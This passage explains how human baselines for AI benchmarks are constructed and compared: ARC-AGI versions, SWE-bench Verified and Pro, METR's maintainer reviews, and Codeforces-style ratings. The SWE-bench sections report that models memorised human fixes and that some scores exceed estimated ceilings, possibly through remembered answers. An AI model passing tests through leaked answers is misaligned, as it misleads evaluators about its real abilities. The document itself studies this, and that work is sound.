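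The 98% is harder to trace. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that two people, whom it does not describe, scored 97% and 98% on the private evaluation puzzles and together solved all of them. ARC Prize's (2025) launch announcement for ARC-AGI-2 lists 98% as the ARC-AGI-1 score of a "human panel (at least 2 humans)", but according to a note, the panel's score comes from the public puzzles. For 97.8% of those, at least one of about ten crowd workers found the solution within two attempts. The 98% could therefore be one strong solver's score or the combined score of about ten crowd workers.

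The same announcement gives the panel's average score as 64.2% and says that all its scores allow two attempts. However, 64.2% is the crowd workers' score with three attempts.

The choice of baseline mattered in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, or 88% with far more computing power. Chollet and colleagues say this surpassed the nominal human baseline for the first time. Both scores were above the crowd workers' average and below 98%.

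### How 60% and 100% can both be true

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues ran their own tests with 407 members of the public in supervised sessions, mostly in San Diego. They paid each person $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. Participants didn't need relevant experience, and no background factor in the survey, such as occupation or mathematical training, clearly predicted how well people did. The median time on a puzzle was 2.3 minutes.

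About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, according to ARC Prize's results summary, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A puzzle stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts, though for puzzles with several parts, solving one part was enough at the first screening. The launch announcement gives human scores of 60% for the average test-taker and 100% for the panel.

To see how both can be true, suppose ten people try the same ten puzzles, and six of them solve each puzzle, though not always the same six. Of the 100 attempts, 60 succeed, so the average person scores 60%. But each puzzle has at least two solvers, so the panel scores 100%, even if no one solves more than seven puzzles.

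A model's score from a single run should be compared with the 60%, because both measure how one solver does with two attempts per puzzle. To compare a model with the 100%, researchers would need to run it nine or ten times and count every puzzle that at least two runs solved. Similarly, a fair comparison with FrontierMath's eight teams would take eight runs.

The selection rule guarantees the panel's 100%, like the any-of-two score on GPQA Diamond, but a new panel might score lower. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that some very hard puzzles must have passed by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it. A puzzle that passed this way would have only a 26% chance of passing again with nine new testers.

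Reports often misdescribe the panel. The Decoder wrote that "a panel of 10 experts" reached 100%, but the testers were not experts, and no fixed group of ten took the whole test. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) copies a leaderboard that includes the claim that at least two of about 400 people solved each puzzle. This makes the puzzles sound much harder for people than they were, because only about ten of the 400 tried each one.

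The 60% has problems of its own. Chollet and colleagues report several other averages from the same tests:

- 62% of attempts succeeded across all the candidate puzzles, including those later rejected.
- 66% succeeded across the puzzles that were kept.
- The success rate was 75% when they combined the results puzzle by puzzle.

The last two include the large training set, which is easier. The LessWrong post instead estimates from a chart that an average of 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. With nine or ten people per puzzle, that is a solve rate of 48% to 53%.

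All these figures probably understate what people can do when they persist. Any puzzle that a participant viewed for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn the most by skipping hard puzzles, as the LessWrong post notes. No one is known to have attempted all 120 semi-private puzzles, which would take more than four and a half hours at the median pace, so it is unclear what a patient and capable person would score.

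### From 3% to 92.5%

In May 2025, the best models scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which Chollet and colleagues considered too low to be meaningful. Land reached 72.9% in February 2026 with a system that cost $39 per puzzle, and ARC Prize listed a score of 92.5% in July. That is 154% of the average test-taker's 60%, or about 175% of the LessWrong estimate of 53%, but below the panel's 100%. People would therefore still appear to be ahead on a chart that showed only the panel, even though the model had far outscored the typical person.

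The high score also suggests that few puzzles have an unfair answer key. ARC Prize allows two guesses partly because some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous, and the LessWrong post raised the possibility that many have several equally good answers. If a puzzle had four such answers, two guesses would include the one in the answer key only half the time. If a model scores 92.5%, at most 15% of the puzzles could have four equally good answers, unless the model was lucky or had learned which answers the puzzle writers prefer.

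Models may also have benefited from practice on similar puzzles, which the human testers had not had. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the next version, reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt had not said which number stood for which colour. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. It suspects that developers, intentionally or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the test no longer required much adaptation.

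### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

About ten people tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt of up to 30 minutes per game, but could restart the current level. A game qualified only if at least two people finished every level. On this basis, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans. Its table for the 25 public games shows that people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. In one game, two of 14 players finished.

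A model's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as how many levels it completes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the level score is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but the paper's text and the ARC Prize scoring guide both set the maximum at 115%.

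The baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level on their first try at the game. With an even number of people, it is the higher of the two middle values. The median excludes people who failed the level, so h comes from a higher-ranked tester on harder levels, which fewer people complete. With ten testers, h is the sixth-best result if all of them complete the level, but the second-best if only three do.

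At first, the baseline, h, was always the second-best result, and the cap was 100%. ARC Prize changed both in April 2026. It changed the baseline because one player's lucky choice could make it unrepresentative, and the cap because a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Here is an invented example:

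| Level | Human baseline (actions) | Model (actions) | Level score | Points towards the game score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (156% before the cap) | 7.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 56% | 11.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 17.1 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 25% | 8.3 |
| Total | 150 | 218 | | 57.7 |

The model finishes the whole game and scores 57.7%. If it had failed level 5, it would have scored 49.3%. A model that completes only four levels cannot score above 66.7%, however few actions it uses.

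A model can score above 100% on a level and use the extra points to make up for a weaker one, but its score on a game or the whole benchmark can't exceed 100%. In the example, a model at the cap on the first four levels could take 59 actions on the last, against a baseline of 50, and still score 100%. ARC Prize's claim that a score of 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level is therefore not quite right. The score also doesn't show large leads, because a model reaches the cap with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline and gains nothing more by using half as many as the baseline.

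momom2, a forum user, objects that the method guarantees a high human score and prevents the measurement of superhuman performance. Both criticisms are largely right. "Human level" is 100% by definition, and ordinary people would score much less. Exactly ten people played each of five public games, and ARC Prize lists how many levels each of them completed. Even if all ten had been as efficient as possible, the limits for unfinished games would have held their average to 67%. Their true average must be lower, because about half of the people who complete a level use more actions than the median.

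### Equal conditions for people and models

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference comes mostly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With that harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including "none".

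Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Without the cap, completing a level in exactly half as many actions as the baseline would have scored 400%.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had said in July that retaining reasoning and condensing the history tripled Sol's score.

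The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people in at least one respect. A person who has just worked out what a key does remembers the reasoning on the next move and doesn't have to decide what to write down. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap that no human tester had. But the testers had no scratch pad, while Astra could keep exact written notes in both harnesses.

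People and models also faced different time pressure. The scoring rule doesn't penalize thinking time, so a model can plan before each move for as long as its budget allows. People had to stop after 30 minutes and earned more by finishing more games, which gave them a reason to act quickly and try things out. If ARC Prize had paid them for using few actions, the baseline would probably have been lower and Astra's lead smaller. ARC Prize does stop models at five times the baseline number of actions, but by then a level is worth at most 4%.

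People also see the games as coloured pictures, while models usually get a table of 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues in its subtitle that "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes instead that the number format was not the obstacle. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness that researchers had built for a few public games. But the same harness left the model at 0% on another game, and it may have made the first game's grid easier to interpret. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines the question more directly on similar puzzles by testing models with both text and images, and with and without programming tools.

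Cost is the one comparison that still clearly favours people. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

Even with these differences, the average tester is unlikely to match Astra's 99.9%. The 62.7% is harder to compare with human performance. It is close to the 67% limit for people on the five public games, but Astra played different games, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, but ARC Prize later wrote in its testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize could settle the question by scoring every tester on the semi-private games with the formula it uses for models, counting unfinished levels as zero, and publishing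 the average.

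## SWE-bench Verified: repairs compared with the human fix

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of how well AI models repair software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The human reference is the fix a programmer wrote before the problem became a benchmark task, whereas ARC Prize set its human baselines by testing hundreds of people.

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. Someone then writes a change to the code, known as a patch, and submits it with new tests. The project's maintainers review the patch and merge it into the code if they are satisfied.

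A model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how a program then runs two sets of tests the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

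The tests for the fix come from the same submission as the human patch, so the human patch necessarily scores 100%. Its author could write the tests to suit the patch, discuss both with the maintainers and revise them as often as necessary. The model works only from the issue and submits once. The human score of 100% follows from how the organisers chose the tasks, as it does on First Proof's mathematics problems. A claim that models have reached nearly 100% of the human baseline on SWE-bench Verified therefore isn't based on a test of engineers.

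### The search for a measured baseline

No published study seems to have tested engineers on SWE-bench Verified under the same conditions as the models. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to score below 100% but did not measure how far below.

The closest thing to a direct test covers only six issues, about 1% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix them. Four of the issues were supposed to take less than 15 minutes each; they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. These times are some evidence of how long the tasks take, but it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code.

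*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts human performance at about 87% with 15 minutes per task, but gives no source beside the figure. This is hard to believe, because developers who reviewed the tasks for OpenAI estimated that only 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and METR's timings suggest that even this estimate was optimistic.

### What the 93 annotators did

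In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers with Python experience check 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench. Three developers looked at each task, so each judged about 55 on average. They rated from 0 to 3 how clearly the issue described the problem and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write the fix.

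OpenAI did not ask the developers who reviewed the benchmark's tasks to write any fixes. They had to pass a qualifying test and had time to get to know each project, but most did not need to be experts in its code.

OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three developers gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 539. OpenAI picked 500 of these, keeping as many of the longest tasks as possible. In one unfair task from the original set, the tests required a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

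The developers' time estimates for the final 500 tasks are as follows:

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Tasks | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 9% |

About 90% of the tasks should therefore take less than an hour, and only three should take more than four hours. But the estimates assume that the engineer finds the solution, so they don't show how many engineers would succeed.

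Reading a task is also a weaker check than attempting it, because a reviewer can easily overlook a hidden requirement that would have stopped anyone who tried to write the fix. Unlike GPQA's validation, OpenAI's annotation didn't produce a human score. It also left flawed tests in the benchmark.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision and describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

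OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82, had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insist on details of one particular solution and reject others that work just as well.
- In 26 tasks, the tests check for features that the description doesn't mention.
- The other seven tasks have miscellaneous problems.

One task asks for an improvement to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named "get_annotation" from the human programmer's fix. The task description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behavior. Another task comes from a human patch that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three bugs even though the description covers only one.

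The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every solution written independently of the human one, a perfect engineer would score 83.6%, which would be the answer-key ceiling. The audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. These probably contain few tests of this kind, since o3 solved them consistently, unless o3 had been trained on the fixes.

Brand and Denain had estimated a higher ceiling in 2025. The five best submissions to the public leaderboard had all failed the same 85 tasks. Brand and Denain examined 40 of these and judged 14 faulty. Extending that rate to the other hard tasks gave an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark, and therefore a ceiling of 90% to 95%. The two reviews differ mostly in the share of hard tasks judged faulty, which was 35% for Brand and Denain and 59% for OpenAI. They examined different sets of tasks, and there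 is no sharp line between an unfair test and one that a good engineer could have anticipated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it still gives the error estimate of 5% to 10%.

### How models passed 84%

Scores on SWE-bench Verified have passed 84%, although slow progress just below that level had made the benchmark seem close to its ceiling. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Two months after the audit, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives 96.0%, averaged over five runs.

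A score of 96% means that Opus 5 fails 20 tasks in an average run. According to OpenAI, 82 tasks have flawed tests that reject correct work. Even if all 20 failures are among these, Opus 5 still passes at least 62 of the 82, or 76%.

As with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the estimated ceiling may be too low, or the models may know the key. Suppose an independent, correct solution has a probability r of passing a flawed test. The ceiling is then

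0.836 + 0.164r

It is 88% when r is 0.25 and 92% when r is 0.5. To reach 96% honestly, a solver needs an r of about 0.76.

Some of that is plausible. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, which can include tasks it solved in some of its 64 runs. A model familiar with a project's conventions might pick the expected name for a function, and a thorough one might fix neighbouring bugs without being asked. Stronger models should be better at both. It is much less plausible that a solver could anticipate three out of four of these hidden requirements from the issue and the code alone.

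OpenAI has direct evidence that models remember some of the fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that the web framework Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. This example is less clear-cut than it looks, because a human programmer who had used the later version of Django might have remembered the setting too.

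OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of the human fix or the task description for at least some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the key lines of a fix from a short hint.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function that a patch had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
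- Gemini 3 Flash recalled a task's description and fix when given only its identification number.

GPT-5 had access to the answers while it wrote the questions, so a second model checked that the questions hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases of memorization. OpenAI's post doesn't report what share of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, which would show how much memorization adds to the scores.

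Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain its models' progress. It had a Claude model compare each of Mythos Preview's patches with the human fix and estimate the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised the fix. At Anthropic's reference setting, this flagged between 8% and 15% of the tasks on each of three versions of SWE-bench. Removing those tasks reduced Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, so most of its 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified remained.

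This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is a better programmer than Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence about the ceiling. Mythos Preview scored about 10 points, or 51 tasks, above 84%. The screening flagged roughly 40 to 75 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, which could be enough to account for all 51. Anthropic concedes that its results are consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder flagged tasks. A model could also remember just the name of a function and write the rest itself, which would be hard to detect by comparing patches. Checking how many of the flagged tasks are among OpenAI's 82 would help show whether memorisation explains the score above 84%.

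*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduces a benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified but with more recent issues. It reports that the OpenHands software with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best result on the newer issues was 19.25%. Models remembering older issues could produce such a gap, but so could differences in how the tasks were selected. Screening alone roughly doubled GPT-4o's score on the original SWE-bench, from 16% to 33.2%, when OpenAI's annotators removed unfair tasks.

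Scores of 96% most likely reflect a mixture of good guesses about hidden requirements, remembered fixes and some tasks that OpenAI's reviewers judged too harshly. A human baseline would help separate these causes, but the benchmark lacks one. If engineers who had never seen the projects attempted the 82 flawed tasks, their success rate would directly estimate r for people. A 20% pass rate would probably mean that memory explains much of the models' success on these tasks, while a 70% pass rate would mean that the 84% ceiling was wrong.

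### The successor has the same problem

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder version that requires larger code changes. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

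Some of these broken tasks don't lower the ceiling, because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. This affected 4% of the tasks according to the first review and 9% according to the engineers. Leaving those out of the broken tasks puts the ceiling at roughly 76%, if the rest reject all independent solutions. Anthropic's September system card gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, again above the estimated ceiling. The same card no longer lists a score on SWE-bench Verified.

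According to OpenAI, the problem arises because programmers write the tests in a patch to check that particular patch, and have no reason to allow for every other way of resolving the issue. When benchmark builders reuse those tests to grade other solutions, the scores depend partly on whether a solution is correct and partly on whether it resembles the human fix.

### Maintainers as judges

The human patches originally had to satisfy a reviewer and pass a set of tests. In March 2026, METR published a study of how well AI patches meet that standard. It recruited four active maintainers by email: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

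The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 were apparently failed patches that METR included to check whether the tests had been unfair. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, from a randomly chosen half of the tasks.

METR told the maintainers that some patches came from people, but not who or what had written each one. It put the patches into private copies of the projects as they had been at the time, and removed leftover debugging files from the AI patches. The maintainers saw several patches for the same issue, but in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient in later rounds.

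The blinding was imperfect because maintainers could have recognised the human patches, which are part of their projects' code, and AI patches often have a recognisable style. If maintainers judged patches more harshly when they thought AI had written them, the study would understate the quality of the models' work.

METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The automatic checks that usually run on a new patch were unavailable, so METR told the maintainers the patches had passed a set of tests. The maintainers also had to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the models to write proper ones, and this favoured the models.

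### Why maintainers rejected a third of the human patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. Most of their objections seem to have been small. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to an acceptable version, and about 85% of the patches as at least 80% of the way there. METR takes this as a sign that the last step of review is partly a matter of taste.

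Project standards may also have changed, since half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier. Someone other than METR's reviewer may have approved the original patch. The study can't separate these causes from ordinary disagreement between maintainers.

METR uses the 68% as its human baseline and divides each model's score by it, so 34% becomes 50%. Scores from the automatic tests don't change, because the human patches all pass those tests. METR also assumes the maintainers would have rejected every AI patch that failed the tests.

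After this adjustment, the models score 24.2 points lower with maintainers than with the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap is 34.9 points. The average scores follow from these two gaps. If the tests pass a share A of the patches and the maintainers accept a share M, then

A − M = 34.9 and A − M/0.68 = 24.2

which gives about 57.6% for A and 22.7% for M, or 33.4% after the adjustment. So a little over 40% of the AI patches that pass the tests would still be unacceptable, even allowing for how often maintainers reject human work.

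METR's error figures leave out the uncertainty in this adjustment, so the size of the gap is less certain than they indicate. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%. The gap would be about 15 points at the lower end and about 29 at the upper end, so it is real across the whole interval.

Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, breaking other parts of the project, and failing to solve the problem. The last reason matters most for the benchmark because it shows that the tests accept some wrong solutions as well as rejecting some right ones. Better code quality accounted for most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

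METR found much less evidence than OpenAI that the tests reject good work. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, and its maintainers also turned down many good human patches. A task can also have an unfair test even when the model's patch for it is bad.

### Limits of the maintainer study

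The panel had only four people. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether the AI patches were worse there or the reviewer was stricter.

The models are also old by now, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year older than the best models of late 2026. METR has only weak evidence on whether maintainers' verdicts improve more slowly than test scores. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

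### Three human scores for the same patches

The same human patches get three scores in METR's results, depending on who judges them and how strictly. The AI scores below are averages for the five models, calculated from the gaps METR reports.

| Standard | Human patches | AI patches | AI as a percentage of human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passes the benchmark's tests | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| Maintainer rates it at least 80% of the way to acceptable | about 85% | 34% | 40% |
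| Maintainer would merge it as it is | 68% | 23% | 33% |

The models' percentage of baseline falls from 58% to 33% across the rows, even though the patches are the same in each. The tests are the easiest standard for the models to meet, and they also give people their highest score. This is partly because the human patches and the tests were written to work together, whereas a maintainer can object to anything.

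The human patches had already been through review before the projects merged them, so even the 68% is not a baseline for engineers doing the same job as the models. METR warns against reading its results as a comparison under equal conditions. A fair comparison would use engineers' first drafts, written from the issue alone, and maintainers would presumably accept fewer of those. If they accepted 45%, for example, the models' 23% would be about half the human score instead of about a third.

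## Contests: AI ranked among human competitors

Programming contests allow a much fairer comparison between people and AI than SWE-bench Verified does, because many motivated people attempt the same new problems under the same rules. For each problem, competitors write a short program that has to give correct output on hidden tests within a time limit. Since the problems are new, competitors can't have memorised the solutions.

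AI models' ratings usually come from Codeforces, a website that runs frequent contests open to anyone. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school pupils, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for teams of three university students. AtCoder, a Japanese site, invites about a dozen of the world's best competitors to its annual finals.

### The chance of solving a problem

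Codeforces rates competitors with a system close to the Elo ratings used in chess. Mike Mirzayanov, who created the site, explained in a blog post that two competitors' ratings give the probability that one will finish above the other. After each contest, people who placed higher than their ratings predicted gain points, and those who placed lower lose points.

Problems have ratings on the same scale. A competitor rated 2000 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2000 during the contest. In general, the probability that a competitor rated r solves a problem rated d is

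1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

If the competitor rated 2000 tries a problem rated 2400, the exponent is 1 and the chance of solving it is 1/11, or 9%. For a problem rated 1600, the chance is 10/11, or 91%. Apart from the units, this is the Rasch model that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty MMLU questions.

### Rating a model

Researchers can use the formula in reverse to rate a model. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) do this in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark of 584 contest problems. They record which problems a model solves and find the rating that best fits those results. Suppose a model solves 15 out of 20 problems rated 2000. Its odds of success are 3 to 1, so its rating is 2000 + 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 2190, with a standard error of about 90 points.

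If the model had solved all 20, the best-fitting rating would be infinite, because a higher rating would always fit slightly better. Zheng and colleagues prevent this by assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. The rating of a model that solves everything would then depend heavily on that assumption.

Another method starts from the model's place in a contest. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, work out where a model would have finished in a past contest and find the rating that predicts that place. If the human competitors have ratings r₁ to rₙ, the expected place of a model rated r is

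1 + Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Each term in the sum is the probability that one competitor beats the model. Against three people rated 1600, 2000 and 2400, a model rated 2000 has an expected place of 1 + 0.09 + 0.5 + 0.91, or 2.5, the middle of the four places. Quan and colleagues print the equation without the initial 1, but the omission makes little difference unless the model finishes near the top.

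OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also rates the company's models by where they would have placed, using simulations of 12 Codeforces contests held after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o got a rating of 808, o1 got 1673 and an early version of o3 got 2724, which would have put o3 among the 200 best active competitors. According to the paper's list of results, o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems (72%). The very best human competitors solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

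### Attempts, speed and computing power

OpenAI generated 1,162 programs per problem with o3 and let it submit ten, counting the problem as solved if any of them passed. A scoring function that OpenAI had trained chose the ten. The paper also lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct for each problem, which makes it possible to calculate how o3 would have done with less help:

| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
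|---|---:|
| One, chosen at random | about 46 |
| Ten, chosen at random | about 62 |
| Ten, chosen by the scoring function | 73 |

On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function selected one. Human contestants can also submit more than once, but they can't write a thousand programs during a contest.

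A specialised version of OpenAI's o1 competed live in the 2024 IOI. Under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 out of 600, around the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

Extra computing power can help even when the submission limit stays the same. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a small Nvidia model scored 291 on the 2025 IOI problems. It reached 468, enough for gold, when it repeatedly generated, tested and improved solutions.

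Differences in attempts and tools make published ratings hard to compare. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and the ability to run code. Zheng and colleagues gave the model one attempt and no tools, and got 2116 at its high reasoning setting. A model rated 2116 would have a 16% chance of solving a problem rated 2400, while a model rated 2719 would have an 86% chance. When Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini ten attempts at its medium setting, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They attribute most of the remaining gap to tools.

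Speed is harder to treat fairly. On Codeforces, faster solutions earn more points, so people's ratings partly reflect how quickly they work. Quan and colleagues assume that models answer within the first minute, but deduct points for failed attempts. Zheng and colleagues ignore speed, and estimate that assuming instant answers adds 200 to 300 points to a rating. As a compromise, for each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts.

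The formula also assumes that models find the same problems hard as people do, which is often wrong. Only 9 of o3's 1,162 programs (0.8%) were correct on one problem rated 1700, but 59% were correct on another rated 2900. A person rated 2724 would have a 99.7% chance of solving the first and a 27% chance of solving the second. Zheng and colleagues also compared failed programs by o3-mini with those of people with similar ratings. The model made more mistakes in choosing an algorithm and fewer in writing the code. A model's rating therefore summarises its results but predicts its performance on a particular problem much less reliably than a person's rating does.

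Ratings have risen a lot since these papers. Google's February 2026 announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, claims a Codeforces rating of 3455. The best rating in the original LiveCodeBench Pro paper was 2116, while LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro* page lists 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That figure needs checking, because LLM Stats is an unofficial tracker and says the benchmark includes LeetCode problems, which Zheng and colleagues deliberately left out.

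### Rank compared with percentage

A rank or rating accounts for how hard the problems were, but a percentage doesn't. At the IOI, the gold threshold was about 360 points in 2024, 438 in 2025 and 361 in 2026. OpenAI ran o3 on the 2024 problems after that year's contest, and it scored 396, enough for gold. The same score would have missed gold in 2025, presumably because the problems were easier that year.

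Accounting for problem difficulty can reverse a comparison. In LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini solved 75% of the problems that use a technique called two pointers and 37% of those that use a segment tree, a way of organising data. But the segment-tree problems had an average difficulty rating of 2629, compared with 1777 for the two-pointer problems. After adjusting for difficulty, Zheng and colleagues rate the model at 2495 on segment trees and 1923 on two pointers.

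A rank depends on who else is in the ranking. OpenAI puts a Codeforces rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while Zheng and colleagues put 804 at about the 29th, probably because they counted different groups of competitors. Sixth place among school pupils can also reflect a very different level of skill from sixth place among AtCoder's finalists.

Ranks also don't show the size of a lead. At the 2026 AtCoder finals, an OpenAI system scored 8,300 points in the algorithm division and the best human competitor scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

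### AI in first place

In several recent contests, AI systems have matched or beaten the best human score:

| Contest | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---:|---:|
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder finals 2026, algorithm division | 5 of 5 problems | 4,300 points, against the AI's 8,300 |
| IOI 2026 | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 of 600 points |
| Mathematical olympiad 2026 | 42 of 42 points (claimed) | 42 of 42 points |

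OpenAI's system at the ICPC combined several models. One of them, GPT-5, solved 11 of the problems, as many as the best human team.

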